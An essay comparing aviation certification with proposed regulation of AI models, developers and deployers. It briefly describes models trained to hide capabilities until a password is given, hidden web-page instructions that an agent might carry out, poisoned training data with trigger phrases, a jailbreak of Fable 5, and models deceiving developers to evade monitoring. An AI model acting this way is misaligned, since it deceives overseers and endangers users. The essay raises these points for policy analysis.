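The closest AI equivalent of a type certificate would be government approval of the model itself, which the developer would need before releasing it. *Certified Safe* (2024) works out such a scheme in detail and takes most of its structure and vocabulary from the FAA's process for aircraft designs. It also lists where the comparison may fail.

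### A type certificate for models

The scheme would create a new regulator, the Federal AI Administration, and cover only models whose training would take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No model that existed in 2024 had taken that many. The process has five phases, and the developer needs the regulator's consent to move from one to the next.

| Phase | What the developer provides | What the regulator decides |
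|---|---|---|
| Ideation | An estimate of the computing power needed | Whether the model is large enough to need approval |
| Before training | The design and data, a timetable, predicted abilities, safety measures and security for the data centres | Whether training may start |
| Training | Test results along the way, and a plan for proving the finished model safe | Whether to pause training, and what the finished model must prove |
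| Showing and finding compliance | Experiments and arguments for each requirement | Whether the developer may release the model, and for what uses |
| After release | Incident reports, notice of further training, and new tests | Whether to fine the developer, or suspend or revoke the approval |

*Certified Safe* proposes supervising the training of a model much more closely than the FAA supervises the building of a prototype, because a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, so it can be dangerous before anyone uses it. The developer would have to predict what the model will be able to do at several points in its training, then test it at each one. If the model already matched the best existing models a third of the way through, the regulator could stop the training. The predictions would also determine how much security the developer needs, so a developer that guessed too high would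 pay for unnecessary protection, though it would risk a pause if it guessed too low.

A board of officials, inspectors and independent machine-learning experts makes the decisions. During training, the regulator and the developer draw up a certification basis, as the FAA does for an aircraft, and the regulator can add special conditions for unusual features. For example, if tests suggested that the model would be able to use the internet by itself, the regulator could require it to obey the files that tell automated visitors which parts of a website to avoid.

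The developer then runs the agreed experiments. The regulator gets full access to the model, including its internal workings, and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without saying in advance which ones. If the board is satisfied, it issues a "model deployment card" that lists the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal.

*Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths since 2010 as a reason to copy the FAA's certification process. That figure leaves out the two MAX crashes, which happened abroad. A type certificate concerns the design wherever it flies, so those crashes belong in the record of the FAA's process.

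The author lists 13 difficulties and rates five of them "deep", which means that the scheme can't succeed without much more work on them:

- A developer might secretly use an unapproved model inside the company, or release a different model from the one the regulator tested.
- Nobody knows how to write a complete list of safety requirements.
- Nobody knows how to prove reliably that a model meets them.
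- A threshold based on computing power goes out of date.
- The process might slow American developers and cost the country its lead.

Swapping models is a more serious problem than swapping aircraft would be, because a regulator can't see the difference. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to act less capable than it is until somebody enters a password. A fixed threshold would also let through increasingly capable models each year. One of the best models of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it.

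Better monitoring and regular revision could ease those two problems. The second and third difficulties are harder to overcome, because a certificate means little if the regulator can't say what requirements the model had to meet or whether it met them.

### The evidence each regulator would have

Many FAA requirements specify exactly what to measure. For example, the power supply for an airliner's emergency lights has to last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, so the applicant can switch the lights on and time them. A regulator could require that an AI model never help anyone make a biological weapon, but no single test would show that the model complies. A user might ask in another language, pretend to be a vaccine researcher, or spread innocent-looking questions over several weeks.

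Aircraft engineers can also list an aircraft's functions and ask what happens if each one fails, but a general-purpose model's functions are whatever its users ask it to do. *Certified Safe* suggests listing the routes by which a model could cause harm and writing requirements for each, but says such a list is unlikely to be complete. The technology is only a few years old, the worst harm may be unlike any that has happened so far, and weaknesses that look minor separately may be dangerous together.

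AI models have no agreed failure rate either. Research cited in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) found that small formatting changes to a harmful request, with no change in meaning, made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time. A model that passes a safety test might therefore fail the same test with different punctuation.

Levy and Perl want to give AI regulators something like aviation's probability targets. The regulator would first decide how often a system may fail and what range of inputs that limit covers. A statistical tool called RoMA would then estimate the real failure rate. For an automatic braking system like the one in Levy and Perl's own trial, the tool might take a picture of a pedestrian, make many slightly altered copies, and record the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. If these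 scores follow a bell curve, or can be rescaled to follow one, the tool uses the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer.

This method can estimate a very low failure rate without millions of tests, because the curve extends beyond the observed failures. But RoMA's estimate is fragile because it depends on the curve having the right shape where there are no data to check it. Aviation engineers also calculate rates they can't observe, but they start from measured failure rates for individual parts. Researchers compared RoMA with exact calculations on small networks of about 300 neurons and found differences of less than 1%. That is impressive for most purposes, but an error of even a hundredth of a percentage point is 100,000 times larger than a target of one in a billion.

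To certify a whole category, such as all pedestrians, the method averages the results for a random sample of pictures and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. For 95% confidence, the number of pictures needed is about 1.5 divided by the square of the margin. That is about 15,000 pictures for a margin of one percentage point and about 1.5 trillion for one in a million.

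The sample must also resemble real use. A carmaker can collect pictures of streets, but an AI developer can't draw a random sample of the requests people will make after a model's release, and people may find uses nobody expected.

The method is weakest against deliberate attack. Levy and Perl treat failures as random accidents and leave out attackers, just as the FAA's safety assessments leave out sabotage. This is reasonable for an airliner, because locked doors and passenger screening deal with saboteurs separately, but anyone with an account can attack a chatbot. An attacker who finds one request in a billion that gets past the safeguards can repeat it as often as they like and publish it for others. Levy and Perl also warn that the bell curve doesn't fit some systems, such as language models reading text with random typing errors.

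So their tools look promising for a camera that recognizes pedestrians, but they cover only a small part of what could go wrong with a general-purpose model. The more useful idea is that a regulator should publish the acceptable failure rate before testing, much as the FAA sets the pass marks before an aircraft's tests. This works with any method of testing.

Levy and Perl say that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178C or its earlier versions. Their claim depends on what counts as a failure, because in both 737 MAX crashes MCAS did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong.

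Engineers can't trace requirements through a neural network as DO-178C demands, because its behaviour comes from training data and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Zietsman (2026) accepts this in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* and proposes applying the aviation rules to the documents that contain an AI system's instructions. One such document is the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before users start typing. It would have to define success, explain how somebody will check the results, and state when the instructions need another review.

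A company could do this cheaply, and it would expose those that had never decided what their model was for. Zietsman reports that 37% of such documents fell below a quality threshold, although the threshold comes from the same research programme that proposes the rules. The larger problem is that an aircraft's computer carries out its code exactly, while a model may fail to follow a clear instruction, or a user may get it to do something else. So a complete system prompt, though good evidence of what the company wanted, is much weaker evidence of what the model will do.

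Zietsman blames this partly on randomness, since a model can give different answers to the same question. But even after a developer turns off most of the randomness, so that the same question nearly always gets the same answer, they may still not know how the model will respond to a slightly different question.

### Neural networks inside aircraft

Aviation regulators face a narrower version of this problem because manufacturers want to use neural networks in aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes EASA's guidance, which adds stages for training and checking the network to the usual development process. The applicant must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent them, and bound how much worse the network might perform on data it hasn't seen. It must also show that the network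 behaves stably throughout those conditions, including in rare cases. Statistical testing alone is not enough, since no finite set of tests covers every possible input.

Christensen and colleagues worked on a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots how to turn or climb when another aircraft gets too close. Engineers have already calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. But even a heavily reduced version of the table takes up more than two gigabytes, and a recent flight computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can learn the table and take up far less space, but it makes some mistakes.

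One solution is to check the network against every entry in the table and store the correct answer wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the computer checks this small list of corrections first and uses the network only if the entry isn't there. The best networks were right for at least 97% of entries, and the corrections made the combined system right for all of them. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combined system took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table.

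This is about as close to certainty as anyone gets with a neural network, and it was possible because the correct answers were already known. Even so, the researchers used simplified systems, which for turns assumed that both aircraft flew at constant speeds. The tables for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger, and checking every entry doesn't directly prove anything about situations that fall between two entries. A general-purpose model has no table of correct answers to check it against.

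Researchers have applied conventional software assurance to neural networks for less critical uses, but only up to Level C, the middle of the five levels. A network that recognizes runway signs has met Level C in research. The more critical Levels A and B need new methods.

The American standards body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are still writing the industry standard for those methods, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Zietsman gives December 2026 as the target for ED-324, and Christensen and colleagues, who use the older name AS6983, call the standard forthcoming. The standard replaces several of the old forms of proof. Engineers would trace the data and the model instead of the code, and give statistical limits on performance instead of showing that the software always does the same thing. EASA has separately proposed guidance on how applicants can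 show that an AI system is trustworthy.

The collision-avoidance network for turns has seven inputs and five possible outputs. Regulators and engineers have worked on systems of this kind for years without finishing a standard, which suggests that a certificate for general-purpose models is unlikely to provide the same assurance as a type certificate any time soon. It could still provide some assurance, because a regulator that sees the test results, repeats some of the tests and can refuse approval would catch more problems than one that learns about a model on the day of its release.

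### What counts as a changed model

Defining what an AI model's certificate should cover is difficult. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards removed and went to fewer customers. If a certificate covered only the weights, a developer could obtain it for the version with full safeguards and then release the other without further approval. The certificate would therefore also have to cover the safeguards, system prompt and tools, much as a type certificate includes an aircraft's operating limits.

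Changing any of these could make earlier test results unreliable, but not all to the same extent.

| Change | Which old results still help | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New weights from a new training run | Almost none | Everything, as for a new design |
| Fine-tuning (further training on selected data) | Most, but only as a guide | A broad sample, including abilities the developer didn't mean to change |
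| New system prompt | Tests of what the model is able to do | What it does by default, and how easily users can override the prompt |
| New tools | Tests of its written answers | Any harm that the model could previously only describe |
| Removed safeguards | Tests that the developer ran without those safeguards | Everything the safeguards were supposed to stop |

Under the proposal in *Certified Safe*, a developer that fine-tunes a model during the approval process must repeat a large sample of the tests. If it fine-tunes a released model to fix a safety problem, it would notify the regulator and could normally keep the model in use while it repeats some tests. This leniency makes sense for urgent repairs, but a change meant to improve safety can itself be dangerous. Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle acceptably, and it introduced a new danger.

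Suppose a developer has approval for a model that answers questions about software. The developer now wants to fine-tune the model on programming, let it read web pages and run code, and allow it to take 500 steps without asking a person, up from 20. The safeguards stay the same. Under a rule like the one for derivative aircraft, the change and the areas it affects would have to meet current requirements, and everything else could keep its old approval.

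The developer could argue that this is the same model with better programming skills, so only the programming needs new tests. The regulator's best reply is that the original approval assumed a person would read each answer before anything happened. Under the FAA's rule on changes that undermine the original assumptions, the regulator would prevail.

The regulator would still have to decide which areas the change affects. The developer might leave out the way the model reads text, because it hasn't altered that. But a web page can contain hidden instructions, which the old model might have included in a summary and the new one might carry out. The MAX's angle-of-attack sensors were an unchanged part that became more dangerous in the same way.

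Allowing more steps raises the chance of a harmful action, even though it might look like a minor change in settings. If the chance of a harmful action is one in 10,000 at each step, a task of 20 steps has a 0.2% chance of including at least one, and a task of 500 steps has a chance of about 5%. Boeing likewise raised a limit in MCAS without updating the safety assessment.

A developer could also split the update into three and present each part as insignificant. An AI regulator would therefore have to assess each new change together with earlier ones, as the FAA must. Developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes its airliners, so the regulator couldn't review every update in full.

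Aviation's rule for software tools would suit AI models better than its rule for derivative aircraft. Under DO-330, the standard for tools that engineers use in certification, a tool that changes needs new approval only for the aspects the change affects. If only the environment it runs in changes, the old approval still applies as long as the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. Zietsman also describes an American rule for medical software, under which a manufacturer states in advance what changes it may make and which results would require a new review. An AI regulator could combine the two rules. Developers could do small rounds of fine-tuning under an agreed plan, but they would always need a new review to give a model new tools, let it work unsupervised for longer or remove safeguards, even if they considered the change unimportant.

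### Withdrawing a model from use

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

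The dispute was about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing the model had found a method that unlocked its full cyberattack abilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. An agreed standard would have helped, because the government and Anthropic disagreed about how much danger was acceptable as well as about the facts.

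The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department said it could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

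Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a program that screens requests. Anthropic said that the classifier blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases and that government researchers had found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", according to the Free Press Journal. Blocking 99% would be excellent against accidents, but it is less reassuring against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. A service can ban users who keep trying, so the risk depends on more than the classifier. Neither the government nor Anthropic had announced beforehand what rate would be good enough.

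An aircraft grounding rests on a finding of an unsafe condition, but the June order had a different legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it applied to foreign nationals from all countries and didn't specify which military uses it was meant to prevent.

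It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user receives answers but not the model's weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Its best argument for calling this an export may be that foreign companies can extract some of the technology by training their own models on large numbers of answers.

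The order's criteria were a poor match for the danger. It didn't require Anthropic to cut off American users, although a method of getting past safeguards works equally well for them. A grounding, by contrast, applies to the aircraft no matter who is flying it. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless", and the public saw its text only because Bloomberg published it four days later. EASA's emergency directive on the A320 named both the hazard and the repair that would end the restriction, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the order.

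The government did act before anyone was known to have been harmed, whereas the FAA did not ground the MAX even after the first crash. A regulator sometimes has to halt the use of a product before a fault is fully proven, but it can still say publicly what it thinks the fault is, how serious it is, and what would fix it.

Anthropic could withdraw both models within hours because they ran on computers it controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do the same, since anyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep running it. The release of such a model is the last decision a regulator could effectively control, so the regulator would need stronger evidence at that point than for a model the developer can still switch off.

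Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued the government over the order on 23 June. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, says in its notice *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case ended after access returned. The lawsuit therefore did not settle whether the government can use export law this way again.

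## Separate duties for AI developers and deployers

An aircraft maker with an approved design must still show the FAA that its factory can reproduce the design, because workers can make mistakes on each new aircraft, such as leaving out four bolts. Copying an AI model carries almost no such risk. A model's weights are a file, and a computer can confirm that a copy is exact by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. If production meant only making copies, that check could replace both the production certificate and the airworthiness certificate.

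Customers usually receive a service rather than bare model weights. A company has trained, adjusted, secured and configured that service, and some of that work continues after the model's release.

### What production means for a model

Training produces a new design, so its closest parallel in aviation is development assurance for software. It also looks the most like manufacturing, because it takes an enormous plant and months of work, and some parts of a factory's quality system would still be useful. For example, training data come from many suppliers, and one could insert text that makes the model misbehave when a particular phrase later appears in its input.

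Protecting a model's weights is more like guarding explosives than controlling quality, because a thief who copies the weights has the finished product, whereas the drawings of a 737 are little use without a factory. A regulator would need different inspectors for this task.

Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into a product. It changes the design too, but developers repeat it so often that it starts to resemble a production line. Each new version goes through similar data checks, tests and approvals. An auditor could look for versions that the developer released without resolving a failed test.

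The live serving configuration is the best match for a factory. It includes the system prompt, the filters, the tools, the software that sends each request to one of several models, and any compression that lets a model run on cheaper chips. Any of these can come to differ from what the developer tested. For example, an engineer might switch off a filter to trace a problem and forget to switch it back on, which would repeat the door plug mistake. The same remedy would help here, a record that stays open until one person has restored the filter and another has checked it.

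This check is easier for software than for the aircraft built at Renton. A developer can send the live service a fixed set of test requests every hour and compare the answers with earlier ones, whereas no inspector can look behind the wall panels of every 737. But mistakes also spread faster in software. If a service handles 100 million requests a day, a wrong setting that affects 1% of requests will affect 125,000 of them in three hours.

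An AI production certificate should therefore concentrate on serving and routine post-training, with security as a separate requirement. Europe has a partial model. In October 2026 the European standards bodies published a standard on quality management for organizations that provide AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. It is the first of the standards on high-risk AI that the European Commission requested in 2023, and it came after the standards bodies had missed two deadlines. The law presumes that companies following such standards comply with the corresponding rules. The Commission hasn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models, so their developers have only a code of practice, which doesn't give them that presumption.

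### Regulating the company instead of the model

If so much depends on how a developer works, a regulator might do better to focus more on the developer than on individual models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI.

The paper starts with the weaknesses of laws that apply to models above a certain size. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when given more time to compute them. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, though it was almost certainly below the threshold.

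Even counting the operations is difficult. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data. It would also have to decide whether a small model has the same status as a large one if the large model was used to find a more efficient design for it. A law could avoid these questions by covering any model with dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities.

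Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a developer's training method, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with a lot of knowledge about them. Testing each model separately could miss what they can do together.

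Supervising the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. The developer would regularly report any major new abilities it found and how it looked for them. It would also report any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a product.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. They contrast this with medicines, which manufacturers usually can't make riskier after shipping. Aircraft resemble both. They have approved designs, as medicines do, but poor maintenance or a software update can make one dangerous years after delivery. The FAA therefore supervises the companies as well as approving the design.

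No review of the 737's design could have found that staff at Boeing's Renton factory were opening door plugs without recording it, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that a regulator needs to look inside the company. But aviation gives little support for dropping design approval. Boeing had a production certificate and an ODA when it developed MCAS, so it was already one of the most closely supervised manufacturers in the world. If the FAA had regulated only Boeing's procedures, nobody outside the company would have had to decide whether the MAX was safe enough to carry passengers.

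A supporter of company-level regulation could answer that the FAA did make that decision and got it wrong, partly because of how Boeing behaved. Boeing played down MCAS and left a unit member's warning unresolved, and closer supervision of its conduct might have exposed both. Frequent updates would also make each design approval more expensive for the time it stayed useful.

Testing models and examining companies can each reveal failures that the other misses. Tests can show that a model has passed a danger threshold while its developer did nothing, and an examination can show that the developer never ran the tests. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have government staff do both. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law regulating companies could include rules about models. They disagree with supporters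 of model approval mainly about which companies the law should cover, and much less about what those companies should have to do.

Aviation is a precedent against basing coverage on a developer's spending. The FAA requires a type certificate for a small company's first aeroplane as well as for an Airbus, because the requirement is based on the danger of the product. A spending threshold of $1 billion would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They are less worried that large developers would split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one.

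A high threshold is a reasonable starting point while only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, since it spares start-ups and saves scarce government experts time. It will work less well as training becomes cheaper. ARI proposes a threshold that combines 10²⁶ operations with $100 million a year in training costs, and would have the regulator review the computing part on a fixed schedule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number, and mentions a product's number of users as another possible measure. Counting users would cover some large deployers that have never trained a model.

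### What the new laws cover

The EU's AI Act divides duties among providers, deployers, importers and distributors, according to the law firm Cooley. A provider supplies a model or a finished AI system, and a deployer uses a system in its work. California and New York regulate only developers.

| Law and group | What brings a company under it | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model providers | Supplying a general-purpose model in the EU | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; for the most capable models, also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
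| EU AI Act, system providers | Supplying a system for a high-risk use | Manage risks and quality, keep documentation, make human oversight possible, report serious incidents | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, deployers | Using a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, have competent people oversee it, monitor it, keep logs | Same dates as for system providers |
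| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each release, report critical incidents | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same thresholds as in California | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement that the developer must keep up to date | January 2027 |

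The later European dates come from an amendment that took effect in July 2026. Most of the EU's rules for high-risk systems, and for the hospitals and employers that use them, will not apply until December 2027, but the EU will be able to enforce its rules for model developers before then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a wider role.

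SB 53 is the closer American match for a production certificate. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights, outside assessments, internal governance and incident response. The developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. An aircraft manufacturer also writes its own quality manual, but the FAA approves the manual and sends people to the factory. California does neither, so a developer could write a vague framework and fully comply with it. The maximum penalty is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

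Under SB 53, the developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to require publishing a new report. Aviation's rule for changed products at least requires the FAA to agree that a change is not significant. A developer that viewed a change as Boeing viewed MCAS could decide on its own that the change was too small to report.

New York goes a little further. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. But the statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it is more like registering a car than passing a factory audit. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according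 to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which also reports that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027. A week later, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

New York's reporting deadline is better than California's, and its starting point is better than aviation's. California gives developers 15 days after they discover a critical safety incident. New York gives them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. An aircraft manufacturer has 24 hours, but they don't start until it has traced the event to a defect.

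Both states define a critical incident narrowly. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Most other cases also require actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An airline has to report a fire or a serious crack even if everybody lands safely, and these reports are valuable because they arrive before an accident. A developer whose most dangerous model is stolen should have to tell the government that day.

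### Which deployers resemble airlines

An airline's duties would suit some deployers quite well. A bank or hospital that uses an AI agent decides what work to give it, which records it may open and who supervises it. A regulator could write those choices into something like operations specifications, and later withdraw one permission without affecting the others. The equivalent of proving flights could be a trial period in which the agent gives advice that nobody acts on, while staff make the same decisions without seeing it. A minimum equipment list could let an agent keep working without its translation tool but require it to stop if its activity log fails.

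The comparison with aviation fails because AI has too many deployers. The FAA can inspect every airline, but no regulator could inspect every business that uses a chatbot to answer email. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from every company, apart from small businesses, that used AI in decisions materially affecting people's access to jobs or services. They argue that advertising a job on social media might have counted, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Approval makes sense only for deployers whose mistakes could seriously hurt people, and the EU's list of high-risk uses is a better starting point than a rule for everyone.

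Airlines also have more control over what they operate than AI deployers do. Their mechanics install each modification, and they know which version is on each aircraft. Most deployers rent a model over the internet, and unless their contract says otherwise, the developer may be able to change it overnight. If regulators want deployers to take responsibility as airlines do, developers will have to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available long enough for deployers to test the new one.

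Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that users can rarely tell whether a model is deceptive, because the problem arises in training. Airlines likewise could not find MCAS. Approving deployers can reduce careless use, but it can't make up for a weak review of the model.

### A hospital and its two suppliers

Suppose a European hospital buys an agent that reads patient records and drafts discharge letters. A software firm built the agent on another company's general-purpose model. The hospital then starts using it to rank emergency patients by urgency, which the AI Act lists as a high-risk use. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) notes that a deployer who turns a system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. The hospital bought the agent as an airline buys an aircraft, but it now has some of the obligations of a manufacturer like Boeing, even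 though it can't inspect the software's inner workings.

A sensible hospital would ask the software firm for a version made for emergency patients. Assume it does, and that the high-risk rules have started to apply. The developer must document its model and give the software firm the information needed to build on it. The software firm must assess the risks, explain the agent's limits and make sure a nurse can overrule it. The hospital must follow the instructions, put trained staff in charge and keep the logs. A public hospital must also assess the effects on patients' fundamental rights.

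Now the developer updates the model, and the new version is slightly worse at reading long records. For one patient in 200, the agent misses something important, such as a blood thinner on page 40, and ranks the patient too low. A hospital that sees 150 emergency patients a day would have about 22 such cases a month. If nurses notice one in ten, they find about two, which look like ordinary mistakes.

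A hundred hospitals of the same size would together notice more than 200 cases in that month, and anyone who saw all the reports would soon suspect the update, but it isn't clear that anyone would. A hospital that suspects a risk must tell the software firm and the national authority, and the firm must report serious incidents to the authority. The firm doesn't know what the developer changed. The developer doesn't know what happens to patients, and whether it hears about the problem at all depends largely on its contract with the firm. Hospitals that use other firms' agents built on the same model might hear nothing.

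Aviation closes this gap with defect reports and directives. An AI version would need a duty for deployers to pass defect reports to the developer, and a list of the deployers in high-risk fields that depend on each model. The repair could be as quick as the A320 software fix in 2025 if the developer still has the previous version.

California's SB 53 would not address this fault. Neither the hospital nor the software firm is a frontier developer. Even if more than 50 patients died, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because a catastrophic risk under the law must involve a model that helps with weapons, carries out certain crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or evades control. Federal rules on medical devices might apply, depending on what the agent does.

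A report to either state would also stay confidential. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing these reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already have. This would help officials, but deployers would still have to wait for a warning from the developer or for the states' annual summaries, which leave out names.

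### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for others to download. Nobody has a list of the copies, so a regulator can't find all the operators the way the FAA can with the aircraft register.

The comparison with an airline works better for a hospital that runs such a model on its own computers. The hospital chooses the version, can test it for as long as it likes and won't receive unexpected updates. But it has to find out about faults and install the corrections itself, and the developer may not know that the hospital uses the model.

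The harder case is someone who downloads a model to misuse it. California's SB 53 treats publishing a model's weights as deployment, so the developer must issue a report when it publishes them. But a person who then removes the safeguards with a little extra training isn't a frontier developer, because they have used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations themselves. The legislature acknowledges in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may need further legislation.

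In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a way to reach at least the honest users. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government, and commercial buyers would face penalties if they didn't check the registration, just as employers must check that a new worker may legally work in the country. Suspending a model's registration would then act as an off switch. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should also have to check a model that it downloads for internal use. It probably should, since a hospital needs to know about a suspension just as much when it runs the model itself. The method still wouldn't stop criminals, who would ignore the register.

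### Models that never leave the company

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. These models are comparable to experimental aircraft, which may fly before anyone approves their design but may not carry passengers or cargo for hire.

An AI model inside a company can affect outsiders much more easily than a prototype aircraft in an assigned test area can. The model may have internet access and may write code that ends up in products. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses an unreleased model to make money on financial markets. Under a rule like the FAA's, the developer could study the model in isolation but couldn't trade with it.

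Developers would object most strongly to limits on using models for AI research, where an unreleased model may be worth more than any product. Losing that value would be a serious drawback, but a flawed model used in research could also do lasting damage, for instance by helping to train its successor. A compromise would allow the research under stated conditions, such as restricted network access, complete logs and human approval of changes to safety systems.

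SB 53 doesn't impose conditions like these. A model that only the developer uses is not "deployed", so the developer doesn't have to publish a report on it. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. In New York, a developer can use a different schedule only if the state agrees. According to the analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal assessments public.

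ARI would apply the same safety standards to internal and external use. It would also require developers to report confidentially on how far AI has taken over their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of any important change. The government would learn much more than it does under SB 53, but only after the use had begun, whereas an aircraft needs an experimental certificate before its first flight.

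### Licensing agents like pilots

An AI agent that books treatments or runs a warehouse does work that people used to do, so perhaps it should have to qualify as they did. Pilots and nuclear plant operators, for example, must pass tests, gain supervised experience and remain fit for duty. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) considered whether to certify AI as an operator in this way or as software. Lohn thought licensing AI as an operator was promising but unlikely to work soon, and that software standards were a better fit.

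Human operators differ from one another, so if 1% of pilots would mishandle a certain warning, 9,900 out of 10,000 would still handle it correctly. Ten thousand copies of one AI agent have the same training, so if one mishandles a situation, nearly all of them may, perhaps on the same day. But a regulator can justify examining one agent far more thoroughly than any pilot, because the results apply to every identical copy in the same configuration.

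This argument still holds, although agents have become much more capable since 2020. Experience would also have to be judged differently for agents than for pilots. An American airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying. A company could run a thousand copies of an agent for 1,500 hours each in about nine weeks, but 1.5 million hours of routine bookings would be weak evidence of how the agent handles an emergency. An examiner would need to choose difficult cases and keep them secret so developers couldn't train the agent on them.

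A licence also works partly because a pilot could lose it, and a career with it. Suspending an agent's licence would stop it from working, but the companies behind it would bear the financial loss, and they are the ones a penalty has to influence. Each model update also in effect replaces the pilot, so the agent would have to retake at least part of the examination.

Hadfield proposes registering autonomous agents and giving them identities. Registration seems easier to introduce than licensing, and useful even without it. Investigators can trace an aircraft to its owner by its registration marks, and an agent that buys goods or signs contracts could likewise carry an identifier that links it to a responsible company.

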